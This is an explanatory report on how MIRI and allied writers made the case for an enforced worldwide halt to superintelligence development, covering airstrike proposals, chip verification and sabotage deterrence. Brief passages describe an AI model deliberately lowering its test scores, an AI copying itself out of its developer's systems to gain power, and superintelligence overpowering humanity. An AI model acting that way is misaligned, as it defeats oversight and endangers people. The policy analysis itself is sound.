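# How MIRI and its allies restated the call for an enforced halt to superintelligence, 2024–2025

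## The 2023 call for a shutdown and what it said about force

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. On March 29, 2023, he published an essay in TIME calling for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs and urging governments to be ready to enforce it by airstrike. He also wanted MIRI to publish the essay on its blog, according to a note above the copy on the forum LessWrong. In September 2025 he restated the demand in a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came with a draft treaty. That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a model agreement between states. All these texts call for an enforced halt, meaning a worldwide stop to work toward artificial superintelligence, with penalties, including force, for those who continue, but their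 provisions on force differ. The 2023 essay is the baseline for comparing them. In it, Yudkowsky was blunt about force but left most of the details open.

### Superintelligence, training runs, chips and data centers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but many AI companies say they intend to.

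Engineers create a modern AI system through a training run instead of writing its code line by line. The run is an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside the system until its output improves. A run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. The largest known run in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing, trained Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

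Developers need AI chips for work on this scale, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual standard of comparison, and one "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. A leading developer needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could find and track AI chips because they are expensive and specialized and come from a concentrated supply chain.

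The chips sit in data centers, buildings or campuses with the power and cooling to run them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. GPT-4 was the newest model at the time of the essay, and its training run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month.

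Enforcing a halt on training requires a physical target, and these data centers are very large ones. Epoch AI locates them from satellite images, permits and company announcements, without inspectors. It warns that sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a violator would presumably prefer to build sites of that size.

### Why the halt has to bind everyone

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen". Few specialists are that sure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% said that if AI came to outperform humans at every task, the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be at least 10%.

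If Yudkowsky's premise is correct, the need for a universal rule follows quickly. Looking back in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he sorts dangerous products by whom they can hurt. A product that endangers only willing customers is a matter between them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities or countries can each set their own rules for it. A product that kills people on the other side of the planet calls for treaties. He argues that if data centers were legal only in Iceland, developers there could still advance AI to superintelligence. He also thinks that closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, but would only delay the same outcome briefly.

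Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of how long a pause would last. An American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next competitor caught up, probably a couple of years later.

Yudkowsky turns to force because a voluntary treaty doesn't bind a government that refuses to sign, and on his premise one refusal can be enough to kill everyone. Someone who puts the danger at 5% can still badly want a treaty, but has much less reason to risk a war over one country's refusal to join. Much of the disagreement about the essay comes from different estimates of that danger.

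### What the essay asked for

An open letter published on the same day asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but did not sign. He wrote in TIME that the field had taken sixty-odd years to reach the capabilities it had then, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs and listed what it would require.

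Yudkowsky called on governments to close all the large GPU clusters, the "computer farms" where companies train the most powerful systems. This went beyond a ban on new training runs, because companies also use such clusters to run finished models for customers, and he made no exception for that use.

Yudkowsky wrote that governments should put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years to compensate for better algorithms. As researchers learn to get more out of each operation, a fixed ceiling would allow a more capable system every year. He gave no figure for the ceiling and no schedule for lowering it.

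Yudkowsky argued that there should be no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, he said, China would have to see that Washington was not seeking an advantage. He considered one possible exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

States should track every GPU sold and make immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work did not simply move abroad.

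The essay became famous for a sentence arguing that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

In the last provision, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Nuclear powers already run some risk of a nuclear exchange whenever they promise to defend an ally. Putting the prevention of AI extinction above the prevention of a full exchange is a much stronger position, and he attached no limit to it.

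### Reactions

The next day, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter read out the line "literally everyone on Earth will die", people in the room laughed, and the press secretary answered that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place". VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* misstated the essay by claiming that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that would not stop their research, but it also raised a serious objection, that an American or Chinese strike on the other's data centers would start a war between two nuclear powers. The wording was still in dispute in 2026, when Shapira debated the engineer John Alioto in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* after an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Alioto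 holds that the airstrike line was violent rhetoric and helped bring such attacks about.

### What Yudkowsky clarified in 2023

Yudkowsky answered his critics within two days, in addenda that now follow the TIME essay in reposted copies. On March 30 he responded to the charge that he had called for violence. He wrote that any law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He thought it more honest to name these harms than to hide them, and he invited opponents to argue that the treaty was not worth them. He had proposed lawful force, used by states under an agreement, and he distinguished this from violence by private individuals without claiming that lawful force is always right.

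In an addendum of March 31, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He thought the allies should destroy a dangerous data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. In his example, Britain, the United States and China believe that a large GPU cluster in Russia might annihilate humanity. They would strike it whatever Russia threatened, so they should say so early and clearly, because Russia might go ahead and build if it expected them to back down. He believed both world wars began partly because such clarity was lacking.

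The text supports him on first use, since no sentence in the essay proposes that anyone fire a nuclear weapon. But the essay is less clear than he maintained. The word "conventional" appears only in the addendum, and a reader who had just seen AI extinction ranked above "a full nuclear exchange" could reasonably wonder how far he would go.

He also conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce that it will strike a non-signatory. He offered as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, and wrote that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* replied that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. This is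 a good objection, because Yudkowsky had rested his case on lawful force only the day before. Osirak is a precedent for a conventional strike on a facility before it could operate, but it doesn't show that a treaty can authorize such a strike on a non-signatory. Iraq was also an easier case than Russia, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of this. "I expect that we all die," he wrote in the same addendum. He repeated the proposal in a talk later in 2023. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his "best bad take" as an international coalition that bans large training runs, tracks all GPU sales, monitors all data centers and is willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country". The word "unmonitored" is new. In the essay he had wanted every large cluster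 closed, but a coalition that monitors data centers must be leaving some open.

### Seven questions for comparing the texts

The later documents are long, and a reader can easily mistake greater length for a softer or harder position. This report therefore uses seven questions to compare the provisions on force. Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a shutdown leaves large gaps in the answers.

1. Who is bound? Every state and every military, including countries that never signed.

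2. What triggers force? Intelligence that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster. Construction is enough, before any training begins. Yudkowsky set no minimum size and no standard of proof, and he did not discuss a signatory that cheats.

3. What must be tried first? He prescribed no steps. Sanctions come up in the addendum as one of the costs of a treaty, without a place in any sequence. Only in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he also mentions that TIME had given him a single day to write the essay, did he spell out that the strike comes after diplomacy has failed.

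4. Which means are allowed? An airstrike, with conventional weapons. Cyberattack, sabotage and ground troops do not come up.

5. Who decides? "Allied" countries, some of them with nuclear weapons. There is no council, no vote and no court, and nothing about whether one ally may act alone, as Israel did at Osirak.

6. What limits apply? The target is the data center, the allies announce in advance what they will do, and they do not use nuclear weapons first. He wrote nothing about the people who work inside the building, or about what happens after the strike.

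7. What is said about nuclear war? That the allies should accept some risk of it, and that preventing it matters less than preventing extinction by AI.

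## 2024 to mid-2025: from a demand to a policy programme

Yudkowsky signed the TIME essay alone, but MIRI officially adopted the essay's main demand within a year. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, MIRI put policy first among its objectives. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

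Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the technical problem of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people. In late 2020 Nate Soares wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed". The new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in the update that MIRI had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, while the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than expected. One of his examples was the TIME essay, which had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. He still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than the other plans he knew of.

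Bourgon described the proposals in Yudkowsky's essay as the minimum governments would have to do, and summarized them as an indefinite worldwide moratorium "enforced by an international agreement with actual teeth". He pointed readers to the copy with the addenda on airstrikes and nuclear weapons, but did not mention either himself. If governments lacked the will for a moratorium, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

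Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change of course. She wrote in a footnote that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and that she did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years. She later co-wrote MIRI's first detailed study of how an agreement might work.

MIRI repeated the demand throughout 2024 without adding anything about the use of force. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed some hope that governments would agree to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. In May, under the heading "Shut it Down", the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* set the objective of convincing major powers to end the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. In it, MIRI's communications manager wrote that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only once they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would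 kill everyone, including their children. The document also announced plans for a short book for general audiences. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

In its communications strategy, MIRI promised blunt honesty and "the full unvarnished message", so it is a little surprising that the document doesn't mention airstrikes. But the strategy was a plan for reaching an audience, and MIRI had referred readers to the essay and its addenda only four months earlier, so the omission seems more like a gap than a retreat.

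### How one state could check on another

To enforce a halt, governments must be able to detect violations. In 2023 Yudkowsky had supposed that intelligence agencies would reveal a forbidden GPU cluster. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined the problem in detail in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement but did not trust each other, and that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evading detection. They wanted measures that would make cheating several orders of magnitude harder for such a state, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

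MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the study divides the task into finding out where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do.

Simple methods can locate the chips. States declare their data centers, inspectors count the chips, and cameras and guarded exits show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart thought this could begin almost immediately, although millions of chips already existed and nobody had tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. A more technical method has each chip exchange signals with servers around the world, which estimate its position from its response time. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another device impersonate it.

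It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because training a model and running a finished one both consist of basic arithmetic. One method is for inspectors to divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. A few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer users' questions, so the data center could still produce text for customers. It could not efficiently train a large model, because that requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed. However, the limit might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around it.

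In another method, the operator keeps a full record of each job, and a verifier repeats small parts of it in a data center both sides trust. If the results match, the chips probably did what the operator declared. The operator then adds up all the verified work to show that too little chip time is left for a forbidden run. This accounting can go wrong because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25, and a dishonest operator could hide other work in the difference.

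A government testing what a model can do must know that it is testing the same model that is in use. To check this, secure hardware can compute a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and again during use. Even if the fingerprints match, the test may understate the model's abilities, because the developer or the model itself might deliberately lower the score.

The table gives a selection of the mechanisms, with Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of how long each would take to get ready.

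| Mechanism | What it can detect | Main difficulty | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Declared chips that are missing | Access to data centers | Under 1 year |
| Cameras inside data centers | Chips removed, added or altered | Access to data centers | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Construction of data centers and power supplies | AI sites look like other sites | Under 1 year |
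| Location signals from chips | A chip's approximate position | Theft of the chip's key | 2–4 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Rules out efficient large-scale training | New training methods | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | False records of chip use | A data center both sides trust | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden work on the chip | Mass production of new hardware | 2–5 years |
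| Model fingerprints | A different model substituted for a test | Security of existing chips | 1–4 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Many kinds of violation, including secret projects | Protection from state surveillance | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the approaches they studied needed years of research, but that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Both can be true because states can give inspectors more access instead of relying on new technology. An inspector who may read all the code on a chip, for example, needs no special hardware. But a government would then have to expose secrets that it might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

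The methods also depend heavily on the monitored state's cooperation, but Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike was aimed at a country outside the agreement, which would presumably not admit inspectors. Other governments would have to rely on satellites, spies, hacking, and signs such as unusual power use, along with control of the chip supply. Scher and Thiergart doubted that verification could rely mainly on searching for secret data centers, because AI chips are too easy to hide among other computers. They thought such a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. If they are right, governments could plausibly detect the very large clusters that Yudkowsky wanted to strike, but would be much less likely to detect small ones.

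They left enforcement out of scope. Their only practical advice on it was to build AI data centers away from military bases and ordinary computing, since mixing them would make monitoring and enforcement harder. They also concentrated on computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* has since analyzed how states could check limits on the research that improves algorithms.

### The off switch and the halt

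In May 2025, two members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team tried to place such an agreement in a wider strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher wrote on behalf of their team, not MIRI as a whole.

They distinguish a "Halt" from an "Off Switch". A Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until the field has good reason to believe it can continue without catastrophe. That might take decades. An Off Switch is the equipment, law and institutions that would let governments impose a Halt when they chose to. A country can help build the Off Switch without agreeing that anyone should use it yet.

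The distinction made the immediate request more modest than Yudkowsky's in 2023, when he wanted governments to close the large clusters at once. Barnett and Scher still thought a Halt was the best way to avoid extinction, but they saw too little political support for one and asked governments to preserve the option. They hoped to win over people who doubt that AI will escape human control but worry about terrorism or the spread of dangerous technology, because the monitoring needed for a Halt would also help with those problems.

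Barnett and Scher expected a Halt to develop in stages. It might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Governments would deal with that danger first, then impose a pause of months or years while they built something more durable, and the long moratorium would follow. An American pause could come first and allow time for negotiations, but they did not think it would remain stable.

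The other three scenarios are all, in their view, "reckless and dangerous". In a US National Project, Washington races to build superintelligence and uses it to gain control over AI development everywhere. Light-Touch is close to the situation in early 2025, with private companies competing under little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, rival states keep each other's progress slow by threatening to disrupt it. Barnett and Scher rated the risks of each:

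| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or other bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgments rather than the output of a model, and the "low" for war under a Halt deserves some suspicion. Barnett and Scher wanted the moratorium to be "collectively enforced", and named the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as bodies that might control the Off Switch. They also raised the possibility that the United States might force other countries to halt first. But they listed two open questions about enforcement: how governments should respond to a violation, and what the "escalation ladder" of increasingly severe responses should look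 like. They left the first to the US government, where they thought most of the expertise was.

A Halt that every major power supports may well carry little risk of war, but a single rating can't cover both that case and a Halt imposed on an unwilling nuclear power. Two years after Yudkowsky's 2023 call for airstrikes, which said almost nothing about institutions, his colleagues had thought hard about the institutions but left the use of force to others.

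### Deterrence through sabotage

Meanwhile, people outside MIRI had begun discussing attacks on data centers in much more detail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

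Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that sees a rival racing toward superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. The state therefore has a reason to disable the project without knowing which outcome is more likely. The rival expects this, so it has less reason to race. They thought that the means of sabotage were already available and that MAIM therefore described the existing situation between the great powers, with no treaty required.

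Hendrycks and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe attacks. The first is espionage against developers' communications and staff. The second is covert sabotage, in which an insider or hacker might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs poorly and its developers can't be sure why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. They thought physical strikes would probably be unnecessary and urged states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid such strikes.

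A state might try to protect its project by putting it underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimated that construction would take three to five times as long as for a normal data center and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers would remain a threat. The paper urged states to agree not to try this, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. It also recommended building data centers far from cities and opening them to inspection, so that a rival would not destroy an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

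Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a voluntary moratorium. They argued that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This is a fair objection to a pause that depends on goodwill, but not to Yudkowsky's position, because he agreed about force. Their other objection, that verification was missing, does apply to him, and Scher and Thiergart's earlier answer to it depended on rivals opening their data centers.

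### MIRI's response

David Abecassis replied in April 2025 with MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a series that MIRI says represents only the views of the named authors. He opened with Yudkowsky's line about destroying a rogue data center and identified an assumption in it that MAIM also needs, which is that there is some level of AI progress outsiders can watch for and that stopping progress there will prevent smarter-than-human systems.

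Barnett and Scher drew on his analysis to list what deterrence requires. Each side must know which activity will provoke an attack and be able to see whether it is happening. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened damage must be large enough to matter, and the other side must respond to potential losses and gains in the expected way. They thought it unclear whether these conditions would hold for AI.

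Nobody had agreed on the red line. Rivals' visibility into AI development might also be temporary. They can notice a training run on many thousands of chips, but they may get no warning if a modest amount of further training is enough to make an existing model dangerous. It was also unclear whether states would be willing to act. Barnett and Scher pointed out that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation in US-China relations, and that past sabotage had typically taken place in wartime. Abecassis, too, doubted that powerful states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM, disputes this, arguing that national security officials will understand the stakes.

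The central difficulty is timing. Rivals have to both detect and disable a dangerous project within the "breakout time", the time a state needs to get from permitted work to a dangerous capability. They may have to do this repeatedly, and they could run out of workable methods as the target learns about its weaknesses from each attack.

Barnett and Scher therefore suggested several changes. States could let each other monitor their AI projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over one another's territory. They could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip plants, or by deleting their most capable models. They could also agree on responses that escalate gradually, and on ways to de-escalate. Barnett and Scher also asked whether states could arrange the means of sabotage in advance, and what the "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each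 other's data centers would be. They gave no answer, but the question brought MIRI's work closer to the physical destruction of data centers than anything in its 2024 strategy statements had.

### Sabotage and the enforcement of a ban

Barnett and Scher thought that, with enough monitoring and disarmament, MAIM would come to resemble an Off Switch. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise saw room for "joint off-switches". But the reason for an attack, such as the United States destroying a large data center in China, would still differ between the two ideas.

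Under MAIM, the United States could attack a Chinese AI project even if China had broken no promise. Washington would act on its own judgement that the project threatened American security, and could go on training its own systems until China managed to stop them. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* presents the theory as a forecast of what frightened great powers will do, which does not make the attack lawful. If both countries had joined a ban, the United States would have closed its own large training projects too. It could accuse China of breaking a rule that both had accepted, and other members could judge the evidence by that rule.

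The two approaches also differ in what they prevent. Barnett and Scher imagine that the United States and China somehow convince each other that neither is seeking dominance. Both might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons, and neither would have much cause to sabotage the other. A ban would prohibit that rush. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the fear of losing control gives states a reason to attack even a friendly project, but this holds only if those governments believe in the danger. A Halt could also continue for as long as the safety problem remained unsolved, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the standoff to last indefinitely.

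Yudkowsky's proposed strike on a non-signatory falls between the two. The coalition would be observing the ban itself, unlike a state that sabotages a rival to stay ahead. But the target would never have accepted the ban, and its government would have much the same grounds for calling the strike an act of war as it would under MAIM.

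## September 2025: the book and its passage on destroying data centers

In September 2025 Yudkowsky returned to the problem of a country that refuses to sign, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The following account of the policy chapters relies mainly on the long passages that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes in *Book Review*.

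Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow an AI system through training and can't read its goals from the billions of numbers that result. Training a system to succeed at tasks also trains it to pursue goals, though not necessarily the ones its makers intended. Evolution similarly favored ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. A superintelligence would probably develop strange goals of its own, and keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way to achieve them. It would also, they argue, win any conflict with humans. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes their comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, so they conclude that governments should let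 nobody try to build one.

Kraus finds this intriguing but unproved. He argues that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or what will happen before such a system exists. Weaker AI systems might, for instance, help researchers make stronger ones safe.

### Eight GPUs, a research ban and daily life

In Chapter 13, "Shut It Down", Yudkowsky and Soares present their plan to stop frontier AI development everywhere. On the book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for the ban to last "a long period of time". The plan's first step is to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs into places where observers from several member states can monitor it. This is milder than the 2023 essay, in which Yudkowsky wanted governments to close every large cluster. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*,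 also on the website, they accept that existing chips might keep running existing systems such as ChatGPT, if inspectors could ensure that nobody used the chips for new research.

Because "nobody knows how to calculate the fatal number", Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. It would be illegal to keep nine in a garage unless the international authority monitored them. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* puts the price of nine H100s at $270,000 or more, so few private individuals would reach the limit. They argue that a limit set too low holds up a few people's projects, while one set too high kills everyone. That argument supports a low limit but not eight in particular, since it would also favor four or one. *Article V* of the draft treaty that came with the book sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents.

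Leading training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs, Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, and sites of that size are hard to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that 10,000 advanced chips inside a mountain, running on diesel generators, would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need about twenty. But nine chips use roughly as much power as nine American homes, and satellites would not find them. Governments could enforce the limit at that scale only by tracking sales and sending the police, and airstrikes make sense only against much larger sites.

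The book also calls for a ban on publishing research into more powerful or more efficient AI techniques. In 2023 Yudkowsky had proposed lowering the ceiling on training runs as algorithms improved, but a ceiling works only while training requires a lot of specialized hardware. In *Why a research ban?*, he and Soares write that a single 2017 paper set off the development of large language models. Another such advance might let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, which governments would struggle to monitor.

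They guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, pursuing underground research networks as seriously as they pursue people who try to enrich uranium in a garage. By one of their estimates, only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, so 0.1% of them would be a handful at most. But those experts may well include the people most determined to break the law, and the authors mention some in the industry who say openly that AI should replace humanity. They also suggest paying researchers to work on something else, as the US government did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

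Yudkowsky and Soares write that the change "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". This is partly plausible. They don't ask readers to give up AI tools, and they expect little effect on consumer hardware because AI chips are so specialized. But they support the hardware point by comparing AI chips with ordinary processors, and a top gaming graphics card is much closer to an H100 than those are. A ban would also end investment and jobs that depend on better AI, and people would have to do without whatever future systems might have given them. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organizations consider such policies impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that their plan assumes governments will act soon, and that later plans would restrict personal freedom more.

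Chapter 14 is about how to achieve a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want any country to stop alone and fall behind. They ask leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty, and they ask politicians who aren't persuaded to "at least make it possible for humanity to slam on the brakes later", the fallback that Barnett and Scher had called an Off Switch. Citizens, they say, can vote, protest and write to their representatives. They also write that if everyone came to believe a quarter of what the two of them believe, people would walk into the streets and shut down the data centers themselves, alongside soldiers and police officers. The book cautions readers against private violence. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, it does so in a two-sentence footnote, on the grounds that violence would be ineffective.

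### A nuclear power that refuses to join

The passage on destroying data centers begins with a hypothetical case. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all take the danger seriously. Another nuclear power thinks it is childish nonsense, expects advanced AI to make everyone rich, and starts a data center to push the technology further. In the text that Mowshowitz quotes, the other powers proceed in this order:

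1. They tell the country that the data center scares them.
2. They ask it not to build.
3. They warn that if it builds anyway, they will need to destroy the data center.
4. If the warning fails, they destroy it by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if the country threatens to respond with nuclear weapons.

They should also invite the country to join the treaty. It would submit its GPUs to monitoring and have the same rights and responsibilities as every other member. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the coalition to push a peaceful power into "a lower place in the world order".

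In the book's proposal, the acting states must also make clear that the warning is "not a threat to force compliance" and that they are moved by "terror for their own lives" and for their children's. A promise to bomb a building unless its owner stops work is a threat in the ordinary sense. But the book seems to distinguish a threat made for leverage from a notice of what a state will do anyway, though the government that receives the warning may not see the difference. A blackmailer usually gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has failed, whereas the coalition would still have a reason to strike, because it believes the data center will kill its own people. That makes the warning more credible. It also limits what the coalition can demand, since fear of a data center is no reason to ask for territory or trade concessions.

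The authors' reason for going ahead under a nuclear threat is that "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

### Comparison with the 2023 wording

The table compares the essay and its addenda with this passage and the chip limit, using the seven questions from the first section.

| Question | 2023 essay and addenda | 2025 book |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Every state, including non-signatories | The same; the example is a non-signatory with nuclear weapons |
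| What triggers force? | Construction of a GPU cluster outside the agreement | Construction of a data center meant to advance AI, after a refusal to stop |
| What comes first? | No prescribed steps | An explanation, a request, a warning and an offer of equal membership |
| Which means? | Airstrike | Cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike |
| Who decides? | "Allied" countries | "The other powers", with no council or vote |
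| What limits apply? | The data center is the target; advance notice; no first use of nuclear weapons | Much the same, with "conventional" now in the main text, and no attempt to lower the country's standing |
| What about nuclear war? | Accept some risk of it; preventing AI extinction ranks above preventing a full exchange | Strike despite a nuclear threat, because data centers can kill more people |

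The biggest change from 2023 is that, in the book, the other government gets several chances to stop and a way to join before any attack. The 2023 proposal could be read as allowing an airstrike as soon as the intelligence arrived. The book also includes gentler means than an airstrike, but it doesn't call for the coalition to try those first. Six months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had ranked sabotage, cyberattack and physical strikes by severity.

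The trigger is a little narrower, because the builder must intend to advance AI, which outsiders would find hard to prove. In practice, the offer of monitoring might resolve this, since a government with an innocent project could show inspectors what it was doing. Mowshowitz reads the proposal this way, as a choice between accepting monitoring and losing the data center.

The book softens the earlier position on nuclear war very little. The passage doesn't repeat the line that ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but it does include the commitment to strike a nuclear power whatever it threatens, which Yudkowsky had previously made only in an addendum. Russia, the builder in the addendum's example, is part of the coalition in the book, which doesn't name the builder.

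### Reviewers' objections and the authors' replies

In his Spectator review of the book, *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) wrote that its proposals "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". He doubted that the superpowers would trust one another to keep their commitments, and added sarcastically that China would presumably not object to an American attack on North Korea. He summarized the proposals loosely, saying that the nuclear powers would strike any country engaged in AI research and leaving out the request, the offer of membership and the alternatives to a military strike. But his objection is substantive and still applies when the proposals are summarized more accurately.

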